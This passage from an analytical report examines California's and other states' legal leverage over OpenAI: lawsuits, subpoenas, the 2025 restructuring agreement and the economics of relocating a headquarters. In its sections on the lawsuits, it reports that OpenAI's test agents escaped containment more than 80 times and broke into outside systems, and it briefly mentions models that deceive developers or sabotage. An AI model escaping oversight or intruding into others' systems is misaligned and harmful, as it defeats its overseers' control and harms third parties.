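OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for giving the state so little information. Seven weeks is a short time to answer a broad demand for records, and a detailed account of how the agents escaped could help attackers.

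The attorney general's San Francisco office is about two miles from OpenAI's, but being that close did not get the state the records it wanted. A nearby company can resist a subpoena as easily as a distant one until a judge orders it to comply.

The lawsuit also lets California's lawyers demand internal documents from OpenAI, send it written questions and take sworn testimony from its employees. A judge can fine a company that withholds evidence and, in extreme cases, decide the case against it.

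Being in the same state as the company helps California most with witnesses. A California court can order anyone who lives in the state to testify at trial, including a former OpenAI researcher. A Florida court cannot make that researcher travel to Florida, so Florida's lawyers would have to question her in California, using a procedure that lets one state's courts help with another's cases, and then present the recorded testimony at trial.

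### The two claims and the remedies

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI fooled a particular customer. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its internal policies and ignored signs that the agents had escaped.

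The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court can count one misleading message many times if it reached many people, so the total could be significant even for OpenAI. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million over the marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of nearly 242,000 violations. California won that case even though Johnson & Johnson is based in New Jersey.

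The second claim is public nuisance, which is roughly something that harms or obstructs a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include blocked roads and polluted rivers, but California courts have also applied the idea to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. The paint was in California houses, though none of the companies had its headquarters in the state.

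OpenAI could argue that a series of computer intrusions, mostly against other companies, is not much like lead paint in thousands of homes. Californian officials could respond by pointing to the complaint, which describes the testing as a continuing threat to any computer or network connected to the internet. They would also have to show that OpenAI's testing, rather than hacking in general, causes a substantial danger to the public. It matters that there were more than 80 incidents, because a court would have little to abate if there had been a single accident that OpenAI had since fixed.

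Barmann reports that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's caption lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Damages compensate a victim for a past loss. Abatement removes the source of the danger, which here might mean paying for better containment. An injunction could forbid certain tests until OpenAI shows they are safe. A ban on some kinds of testing could cost a company racing to build better models far more than a fine.

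### Why California relied on older laws

Neither the caption nor the introduction to the complaint mentions SB 53. The state could still rely on it through the Unfair Competition Law, whose "unlawful" category lets the state treat a violation of another statute as unfair competition. For example, an allegation that OpenAI ignored its own published safety framework could support such a claim.

The older laws have some advantages for the state. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The Unfair Competition Law has a lower cap, but the state could potentially count far more violations under it. That law also lets a judge order a company to change its behaviour, while SB 53's main enforcement provision allows only penalties.

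The attack may also fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The part of the definition about models that deceive their developers might apply, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the attack met its conditions.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but has since argued that the law is too weak here. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new requirements might be necessary but would also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that could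 not afford them.

### The Midas Project's complaint under SB 53

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came months before the Hugging Face attack. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for any model with that rating.

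OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work autonomously over long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

The attorney general had not announced any action over this allegation by early December. The office may have investigated privately or decided that the case was weak. SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks, and a penalty is harder to justify when the company complied under a plausible reading of the text.

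The Midas Project could have made the same allegation against a company in Austin or Paris, because it compared a public framework with public information about a model. But a court deciding who was right might want to know how OpenAI's managers understood the framework's wording when they approved the model's release. The state would need internal emails and testimony to show that, and would have to get most of this evidence from people in San Francisco.

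### The same case against a company in Texas

If OpenAI had run the same tests from Austin, California could still have sued it for misleading Californian customers. The state regularly uses the Unfair Competition Law against out-of-state defendants. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, for instance, the California Attorney General relies on that law against a Florida corporation linked to designs for 3D-printed guns.

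California would have found it much harder to sue a Texas company over the testing itself. The models were experimental and had no customers. Hugging Face is based in New York, and the complaint's other examples include intrusions into foreign government databases that held health information. If the managers had also been in Texas, California would have had to base its case on the danger to computers within its borders, which every other state also faces.

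California can argue that the wrongful conduct happened at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, where managers planned the tests and decided how closely to watch them. OpenAI might answer that decisions made at a Californian head office were not enough in *Sullivan v. Oracle*, the overtime case. The state's best reply is that failing to contain the agents was itself wrongful, wherever the agents went afterwards. That would make the case more like *Diamond Multimedia*, the share-price case.

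An injunction against a company based in California would also be easier to supervise. A judge in San Francisco could order an inspection of OpenAI's testing records and call its engineers to explain them. The judge could also give orders to a Texas company within the court's jurisdiction, but might need help from Texas courts if the company resisted.

### Florida's lawsuit

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, more than five months before California did. Its complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Florida is seeking damages, an injunction, the return of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times the limit under California's Unfair Competition Law.

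The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging self-harm and violence, collecting data from children without meaningful parental oversight, and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Barmann calls the suit similar to Bonta's, but Florida's claims are about ChatGPT and depend on the product having customers in Florida. Florida can make them even though its complaint gives San Francisco as OpenAI's principal place of business.

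Florida also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally. A court must have jurisdiction over each defendant separately, so Florida may have to show that Altman's own conduct, not just OpenAI's, was directed at the state. California would not have to show this for an executive who lives there. Bonta's complaint does not name Altman as a defendant, but it allows for up to 100 more defendants whom the state has not yet identified.

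California's advantage over other states would be greater in a criminal case. Florida had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI by May, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). Florida's police cannot use a Florida warrant to search an office in San Francisco, so they would need help from California authorities.

### Alabama's subpoena and the multistate demands

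On 20 August, Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, almost six weeks before California did. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is addressed to OpenAI's general counsel in San Francisco and orders the company to appear before officials in Montgomery with its records.

Alabama's legal basis is narrow. The subpoena cites one consumer protection statute and no law on data breaches or privacy, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Yet the headline of the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the attack a "massive" data breach. Testing an unreleased model is not a sale to anyone in Alabama, so to win under a consumer law, the state would probably have to connect the test to something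 OpenAI told its customers there about safety.

Alabama's 16 requests to OpenAI are broad. One is for the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The list would give Alabama's investigators potential witnesses, but some employees may have raised their concerns internally because they did not want to involve a government. Most of them probably work in California, so they would depend mainly on California law for protection if OpenAI punished them.

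Alabama would also have to go to court if OpenAI refused. In *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022), Texas's attorney general had demanded records from Twitter, then based in San Francisco, about how it moderated posts. Twitter asked a federal court in California to stop the investigation. The Ninth Circuit held that the challenge was premature because Twitter faced no penalty for ignoring the demand unless Texas persuaded a court to enforce it. An Alabama judge could order OpenAI to comply because of its business in Alabama, but OpenAI could dispute whether tests in San Francisco had enough to do with that business. OpenAI couldn't make that argument about jurisdiction in California, because it is headquartered there.

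States can compensate for distance by acting together. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to Altman about the attack. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, to make sure no one suffered for whistleblowing, and to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could run them safely. The letter did not compel OpenAI to stop the tests, but its request to preserve evidence had more force because courts can punish a company that destroys material after such a warning.

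Later that month, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, a Reuters report carried by the Deccan Chronicle. The announcement came after the letter but before California's formal investigation. The states may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI also had reason to fix systems that had failed to detect the attack.

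Larger groups of states have focused on ChatGPT's users. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children, seeking penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

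| State or group | Legal claim | What it demanded | What it is publicly known to have obtained by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance, over model testing and statements about safety | Internal records, then abatement, an injunction and penalties | The figure of more than 80 losses of control, and a limited set of documents |
| Florida | Consumer law, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and nuisance, over ChatGPT | Damages, an injunction, return of profits and penalties | No judgment or settlement announced |
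| Alabama | Possible deceptive trade practices, over model testing | Records and the names of staff who raised concerns | Nothing announced |
| 15 states, led by Iowa | Possible violations of consumer and privacy law, over model testing | Preservation of evidence, protection of whistleblowers and a halt to some tests | No binding commitment announced |
| 42 states, through New York | None yet; an investigation | Records on business practices and effects on users | A public promise to cooperate |
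| Eight states | Harm to children from ChatGPT | Penalties and safeguards | No judgment or settlement announced |

California was not the first state to act, despite having the headquarters. Florida sued before California did, and Alabama was quicker to issue a subpoena over the attack. California is the only state in the table to have sued over tests of unreleased models, the area where its location helps most. That suit may also reflect the resources of Bonta's office.

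California could share what it finds with other states unless a court order or confidentiality rules prevented it. Those states might then use documents they could not easily have obtained from San Francisco in claims involving their own consumers. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*, expected Alabama to share OpenAI's answers with other states.

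## The 2025 agreement that tied OpenAI to California

In October 2025 OpenAI promised California in writing that it would keep its headquarters in the state. No other frontier developer has publicly made such a promise. Attorney General Rob Bonta obtained it while using his power to supervise charities to review OpenAI's restructuring plan.

### Why OpenAI had to deal with a charity regulator

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit called OpenAI, Inc., incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. Its founding certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the non-profit's property to charitable purposes. In 2019 it moved most of its staff and operations into a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns and stayed under the non-profit board's control. It later proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer oversee the business.

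Under charity law, a non-profit's directors must hold its property for the purposes for which the charity accepted it, much as a trustee would, and can't divert it to private gain. The intended beneficiaries often can't enforce this themselves, especially when they are "all of humanity", as in OpenAI's case, so the state's attorney general acts for them. California's supervision statute lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is following its founding documents, demand testimony and records, and go to court to protect the charity's assets.

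The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites this statute in its opening recitals. The statute also covers non-profits formed elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California, so a charity headquartered in Seattle with a laboratory in San Francisco would come under Californian supervision too.

The headquarters mattered more to the question of which state's law applied. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of non-profits, unions and foundations asked Bonta to sue. The coalition accepted that Delaware law governed OpenAI's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and meetings. But it argued that California had the "more significant relationship" to the charitable assets, because OpenAI had always had its headquarters in the state and had built up those assets there.

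OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had diverted any charitable assets. In a footnote to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they declined to argue about the scope of Bonta's authority or the choice between California and Delaware law while the company was cooperating with both states. OpenAI could still have raised those objections if Bonta had sued. The two sides settled, so no court decided how far his authority went.

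### The inquiry and the talk of leaving

Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024 to ask about its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and how it intended to transfer them, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. The letter described the investigation as already under way. Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta that month to stop the conversion. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was already suing to block it, but Bonta refused to join the lawsuit.

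The inquiry influenced the plan before anyone reported that OpenAI might leave. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control of the business after all. Altman told employees that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Fortune, 2025).

In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* adds that a $19 billion funding deal depended on the new structure. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave". The denial didn't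 contradict the Journal's report, since executives can discuss a move without planning one.

Leaving California would have been a poor defence against a lawsuit over the restructuring. Bonta could have sued before OpenAI finished moving, over assets it had accumulated in the state for a decade, and Delaware's authority didn't depend on where the company had its offices. OpenAI also had to restructure by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters report from April. This deadline gave Bonta much of his bargaining power, because a lawsuit that ran into 2026 could have cost OpenAI the money even if the state eventually lost.

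The prospect of OpenAI leaving could still influence Bonta, an elected official whose state would lose jobs and tax revenue. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI spent months presenting itself as the heart of California's economy, which hinted at what the state might lose.

### Altman's assurance to Bonta

Altman and Bonta spoke in mid-October, around the time OpenAI formally notified the state of the restructuring. Altman reportedly said that he wanted OpenAI to be based in California, and that he would neither leave nor sue the state if Bonta blocked the plan. Bonta was prepared to sue, according to the same report. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had also called Bonta to emphasise OpenAI's presence in the city.

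After the deal, Altman wrote that he had made clear to Bonta that OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued". Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, points out that this conflicts with what executives had reportedly been saying in September. The company may have changed its position, or Altman may never have shared the other executives' view. In either case, he had given up the option of leaving before Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

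### What OpenAI promised

The agreement is dated 27 October 2025, and OpenAI announced the next day that it had completed the restructuring. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 per cent of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and controls it through special "Class N" shares that let the foundation appoint and remove directors.

Under paragraph 1, OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both organisations in California. This is subject to the non-profit board's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law. Paragraph 19(d) requires the non-profit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to move either headquarters out of the state.

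Paragraph 11 concerns the non-profit board's Safety and Security Committee, which can order the business to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The non-profit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to this authority.

Under paragraph 18, members of the non-profit's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. Senior staff of the business must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations, but the paragraph doesn't entitle the state to any particular document.

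Paragraph 24 sends disputes over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides consent to its jurisdiction. The court could therefore hear such a dispute even if OpenAI had moved to Texas. Moving would not end the agreement either, because ending it requires the written consent of both sides.

### Whether California could stop OpenAI from leaving

The non-profit doesn't need the attorney general's permission to approve a move, but the 21 days' notice gives the state time to ask a judge to intervene before the move happens. A notice that leaves out any material facts counts as not filed, so the 21 days don't begin. The attorney general can hire experts to review a proposed move and charge the non-profit for reasonable costs.

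The notice requirement may have a gap. Notice is due before the non-profit consents to a relocation, but the agreement's separate list of decisions that need the non-profit's approval doesn't include moving the headquarters. The business might argue that it could move without that consent and so would never have to give notice. The state would answer that the notice clause makes no sense unless consent is required. The non-profit also chooses the business's directors, so it could probably prevent a move it opposed.

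Paragraph 1 is a stronger basis for a lawsuit than the notice clause because it is a promise to stay, but its exception is broad. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and directors could find many reasons why a move would advance it, such as cheaper electricity or easier access to capital. Courts applying Delaware law usually defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith and without a conflict of interest. The state would have its best chance if internal records showed that the directors were mainly trying to escape supervision.

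Even if the state proved a breach, it might not get a useful remedy. A judge could delay the move while examining the board's reasons, but would probably be reluctant to order OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California indefinitely. The agreement sets no penalty for leaving. The attorney general could claim damages, but the state would struggle to quantify its loss, particularly if most of the staff stayed in San Francisco.

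Bonta's successor could threaten to reopen the restructuring itself. Bonta relied on OpenAI's promises when he agreed not to oppose it, and he reserved all his other rights. California law gives the attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust. But investors have since bought shares in the new company, and a court would become less willing to unwind the transaction each year. The threat is probably most effective before OpenAI sells shares to the public, since a lawsuit over who controls the company could disrupt the sale.

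OpenAI could also comply with paragraph 1 while moving much of its work out of the state. The agreement doesn't define "headquarters" or set a minimum number of Californian employees. One recital predicts that OpenAI will hire more people and expand its offices in California, but recitals normally explain a contract rather than create duties. If Altman and the other senior managers stayed in San Francisco while new research teams opened in Texas, the state would have little basis for complaint.

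### What Delaware obtained without the headquarters

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, ran a parallel review because OpenAI is incorporated there. She opened it on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A year later she issued a statement of no objection in return for commitments much like those OpenAI made to California.

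Not For Private Gain (2026), a report from a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, compares the two states' terms paragraph by paragraph. Nearly all the terms appear in both sets.

| Term | California | Delaware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-profit appoints and can remove the business's directors | Yes | Yes |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Yes | Yes |
| Safety committee can halt releases | Yes | Yes |
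| Regular meetings with the attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| Advance notice of a change of control or mission | Yes | Yes |
| Statement that the non-profit holds charitable assets in California | Yes | No |
| Both headquarters stay in California | Yes | No |
| Advance notice of moving either headquarters | Yes | No |

Delaware obtained the main safety terms from a company with little or no physical presence there. This is good evidence that the states won those terms because of OpenAI's charitable status, not its San Francisco offices. OpenAI could move all its staff to Texas without affecting Delaware's authority. The evidence is imperfect because the attorneys general of Delaware and California worked together, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings might have won less on her own.

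California's review depended on OpenAI's charitable assets, which an ordinary company in San Francisco would not have had. OpenAI's location strengthened the state's claim to act and also let it ask OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California. If OpenAI had been a charity based in Seattle with a laboratory in San Francisco, California could still have investigated, but Washington State would have had the closer relationship to its assets, and Bonta might have played a smaller part.

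### Critics and defenders of the deal

Critics wanted Bonta to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to a fully independent non-profit. They cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a non-profit. It moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. OpenAI's lawyers replied that such cases relied on laws specific to health care, and that OpenAI's non-profit was keeping control.

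The critics' most persuasive objection is that the non-profit must supervise a business with almost the same board. When the deal was announced, every member of the non-profit's board also sat on the board of the business, except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. OpenAI agreed to have a second director serve only on the non-profit's board within a year. As of September 2026, a month before the deadline, it had not named one.

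Critics also thought the non-profit received too little. It gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps for its 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a promise of more shares if OpenAI's value grew more than tenfold. Obsolete argues that this is far less than those profits would be worth if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) complains that no independent appraiser confirmed that the exchange was fair. Moelis did analyse the transaction for Delaware, but Jennings's announcement gave no valuation.

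Bonta argued that he had secured what he was responsible for protecting. In a statement carried by TipRanks, he said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety, and that the company would stay in California. He also had reason to avoid a trial, in which OpenAI could have disputed his authority over a Delaware corporation.

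Some of the plan's opponents gave him partial credit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer active in that campaign, credits the two attorneys general with blocking an attempt to sideline the non-profit's board. That fairly describes the change OpenAI made in May, which the October terms wrote into a binding agreement. Those terms also added the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions.

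The promise about the headquarters is harder to justify as charity regulation. The charity is meant to benefit all of humanity, and most people don't gain from OpenAI having its offices in San Francisco rather than Austin. Bonta could say that a charity is easier to supervise when its directors and records are nearby, but the recitals emphasize jobs, economic activity and tax revenue, which suggests he was also bargaining for the state's economy. The promise was probably easy for OpenAI to make, since Altman had already said he wanted to stay.

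There is little evidence of how well the terms have worked. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the safety committee had formally requested delays to two model releases and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain counts this as compliance with paragraph 11 but found no public information about the meetings under paragraph 18. Those meetings clearly did not give Bonta all the information he wanted, since he subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and then sued.

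The attack also showed a limit of the power to halt releases, because the models involved were still being tested. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could have demanded safer tests if it had known about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about them.

### Why the state has no such hold on Anthropic, Google or Meta

No charity controls the other large developers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's new business, but Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as unique in having a non-profit control such a company. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose, so California's attorney general cannot sue on those grounds.

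The nearest comparison is the trust that will elect most of Anthropic's directors. California might argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is charitable, and so subject to supervision. But the trust holds voting rights in a company funded by private investors, and Anthropic did not begin as a tax-exempt charity whose assets the state had to protect. Google has a charitable foundation that California can supervise, but the foundation doesn't control Google.

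California's law on mass layoffs does entitle the state to some warning from all of these companies. An employer must give 60 days' notice before moving substantially all the operations of a workplace with 75 or more employees at least 100 miles away. That is longer than OpenAI's 21 days, but the law is meant to protect workers and local governments from sudden closures, so it wouldn't apply if Meta's senior managers moved to Texas and left the engineers in Menlo Park. OpenAI would have to warn the state before a move like that.

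California could ask another developer to promise to stay, perhaps in exchange for a tax credit or as part of settling a lawsuit. It would have to offer something in return, because the other developers don't need the attorney general's cooperation to restructure.

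## What a developer would lose by moving

OpenAI has promised to keep its headquarters in California, but Anthropic, Google and Meta are free to leave. News reports use "leaving California" to mean changing the headquarters address, moving the senior managers, or moving the research staff. These moves differ greatly in what a developer would lose and which Californian rules it would escape.

### Address, managers and researchers

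Changing a headquarters address costs little more than filing fees and legal advice. The listed address need not even be a working office. Anthropic lists a private mailbox on Market Street in San Francisco as its principal executive offices. In *Hertz v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court warned that a mail drop or a bare office would not count as a company's principal place of business. A developer that rented a suite in Austin while its executives stayed in San Francisco would still have its principal place of business in California, and would escape almost none of the state's rules.

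If the senior managers really moved, a few dozen people would have to move house. They might be glad to, since California's top income tax rate is above 13 per cent and Texas has no income tax. The company would save less than people often assume. Since 2013 California has taxed most companies' profits according to the share of their sales they make in the state, so where employees work barely affects the company's tax bill. The main disadvantage is that managers would be farther from researchers, a distance Google has recently worked to reduce.

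If a developer moved its managers out of California, the state would lose general jurisdiction over the company and the power to make those managers testify at a trial there. California employment law would still protect researchers who stayed in San Francisco.

A developer would lose the most by moving its researchers, but it would also escape the most regulation. Most of the researchers would lose the protection of that law, and it is doubtful that California could require reports on models the company used only in Texas. The company would still have the duties tied to sales.

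| What moves | Main cost | Californian rules it would escape | Californian rules that would remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The address only | Filing fees and legal advice | Almost none | Almost all |
| Senior managers | Distance from the researchers | Lawsuits unconnected with California; orders to managers to testify there | Employment law for staff who stay; duties tied to sales |
| Managers and research staff | Lost staff, delay, and a smaller local supply of researchers | Also most employment law, and probably reports on models used only elsewhere | Duties tied to sales |

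### What moved when companies left

Tesla is the best-known departure. It moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021 and appears in lists such as California Insider's *California Lost Hundreds of Businesses Since 2020; Job Market Continues to Grow*. In February 2023, Elon Musk announced alongside Governor Newsom that Tesla's global engineering headquarters would be in Palo Alto, in Hewlett-Packard's former head office. Tesla's car factory in Fremont had kept running throughout.

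Oracle moved its headquarters from Redwood City to Austin in December 2020. It kept its California offices and told many employees they could choose their office or work from home. In 2024 its chairman, Larry Ellison, said the headquarters would eventually be in Nashville. Oracle is probably not moving its engineers each time, since it planned two changes of headquarters in four years.

Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and the social network X would move to Texas. X closed its San Francisco office that September, but its chief executive told the staff there they would work in Palo Alto and San Jose, 30 to 50 miles away. SpaceX still builds rockets in Hawthorne, and its AI unit is still in Palo Alto.

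Auger, a small supply-chain software company, followed the same pattern in 2026 when it moved its headquarters from the Seattle area to North Dallas, where its chief executive, Dave Clark, now works. Bishop (2026) reports in *This former Amazon exec is moving his startup’s HQ to Texas* that Auger will keep and expand its 115-person engineering office in Bellevue, Washington.

The work does sometimes follow the headquarters. Wiley X, which makes protective glasses, moved from Livermore, California, to Frisco, Texas, and later said it would make all its 2024 products there. Chevron announced in 2024 that its headquarters would move from San Ramon, in the Bay Area, to Houston, and that its corporate staff would follow over about five years. But Chevron was moving to the oil industry's main cluster, where it already had more than three times as many employees as in San Ramon. An AI developer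 that left San Francisco would be moving away from its industry's main cluster.

The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, argues that centres of innovation move with the headquarters of advanced technology companies. Tesla, Oracle, X and SpaceX are poor evidence for this, at least in the first few years after their moves. The claim is more plausible over a longer period. Tesla has hired thousands of people in Austin since 2021, and managers who live in Texas may find it natural to start new projects there.

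Musk's moves also suggest that companies may relocate for reasons other than financial gain, since he attributed the 2024 announcement to his anger at a state law about schools. Other developers may be less likely to move because one person is angry. At Anthropic, for example, a trust will elect most of the directors after the company sells shares to the public, although the founders will hold just over half of the general shareholder vote.

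### Relocation in the employment statistics

Few companies move their headquarters out of California. *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?* (Bohn, Neumark and colleagues, 2025) used records of all business establishments to follow the state's more than 53,000 headquarters from 2011 to 2021. A net 1,250, or 2.3 per cent, left the state, while 23,800 new headquarters opened and 16,500 closed. The study comes from the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a nonpartisan research group, which corrected some of the study's figures in July 2026.

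The trend was nevertheless unfavourable to California. About 240 headquarters left in 2011 and more than 400 in 2021, while the number arriving fell from almost 230 to just under 200. Companies that left tended to choose states with lower taxes and less regulation. Most of them had fewer than 100 employees, but medium and large companies were more likely to leave than small ones.

The departures removed about 83,200 jobs, or 3.6 per cent of all headquarters jobs in the state. Bohn and colleagues found that the companies' other Californian branches did not appear to shrink compared with those of companies that kept their headquarters in the state. Tesla and Oracle are therefore fairly typical in this respect.

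Earlier research found even smaller effects on total employment. David Neumark, an economist who worked on several of these studies, found that California lost about 11,000 jobs a year to relocation between 1992 and 2004, out of more than 18 million, according to CalMatters' *How to stay calm when Elon Musk says he's leaving California* (2024). Total employment grew by around 106,000 jobs a year over the same period. Even in the two worst years, 1994 and 1997, California lost no more than 0.1 per cent of its jobs to relocation, according to PPIC. Closures accounted for 71 per cent of job losses and downsizing for 27 per cent, leaving about 2 per cent for relocation.

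Ohanian and Vranich, critics of the state's business climate writing for Hoover, counted 352 headquarters that left between 2018 and 2021. They stress lost tax revenue, rents and charitable donations as well as jobs. Hoover also reported relocation professionals' guess that the true number of departures could be five times its count. That would be 1,760 over four years, or 440 a year, which is close to PPIC's figure for 2021. The two sides therefore disagree less about how many companies leave than about how much it matters.

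Geography is one reason for the low numbers. California's main cities are far from its borders, so very few businesses can leave the state without replacing most of their workforce, according to PPIC's *Business Relocation and Homegrown Jobs, 1992–2006*. Unlike a restaurant supplier in Kansas City, a laboratory in San Francisco cannot move to another state and keep its staff.

These averages can't predict what a particular AI developer will do. California has tens of thousands of headquarters but only four or five frontier developers, so the loss of one developer wouldn't show up in the employment figures but would considerably reduce the state's leverage over frontier AI. The data also end in 2021, before the current AI boom.

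### Why researchers work near other researchers

Companies gain from being near many skilled workers, rivals, investors and suppliers, and economists call these gains agglomeration benefits. A laboratory in San Francisco can hire experienced researchers who already live nearby and don't have to sell a house or find new schools for their children. They also risk less by accepting the job, because they could find another one nearby if the project failed. People who work near each other exchange ideas, even when their companies compete.

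These benefits are hard to measure because able people may choose to live in places like San Francisco. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, dealt with this by following 109,846 inventors through their patents and comparing each inventor's output before and after a move. A cluster in this study is the group of inventors who work in one field in one city. The ten largest clusters in computer science held 69 per cent of the country's inventors in that field, compared with 77 per cent for semiconductors and 59 per cent for biology.

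Inventors who moved to larger clusters produced more and better patents. A cluster 10 per cent larger raised an inventor's annual output of patents by about 0.7 per cent (an elasticity of about 0.07). The increase came only after the move, which suggests that inventors were not moving because their careers had already taken off. Moretti estimated that the United States would produce about 11 per cent fewer patents if each field's inventors were spread evenly across the country's cities.

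Moretti also examined Rochester, New York, where Kodak collapsed as photography became digital. The city's high-tech cluster shrank by about half. Among inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or on photography, productivity fell by about a fifth relative to similar inventors in other cities. An elasticity of 0.07 would predict a fall of only 4 or 5 per cent, so the general decline of the local economy probably explains some of the drop.

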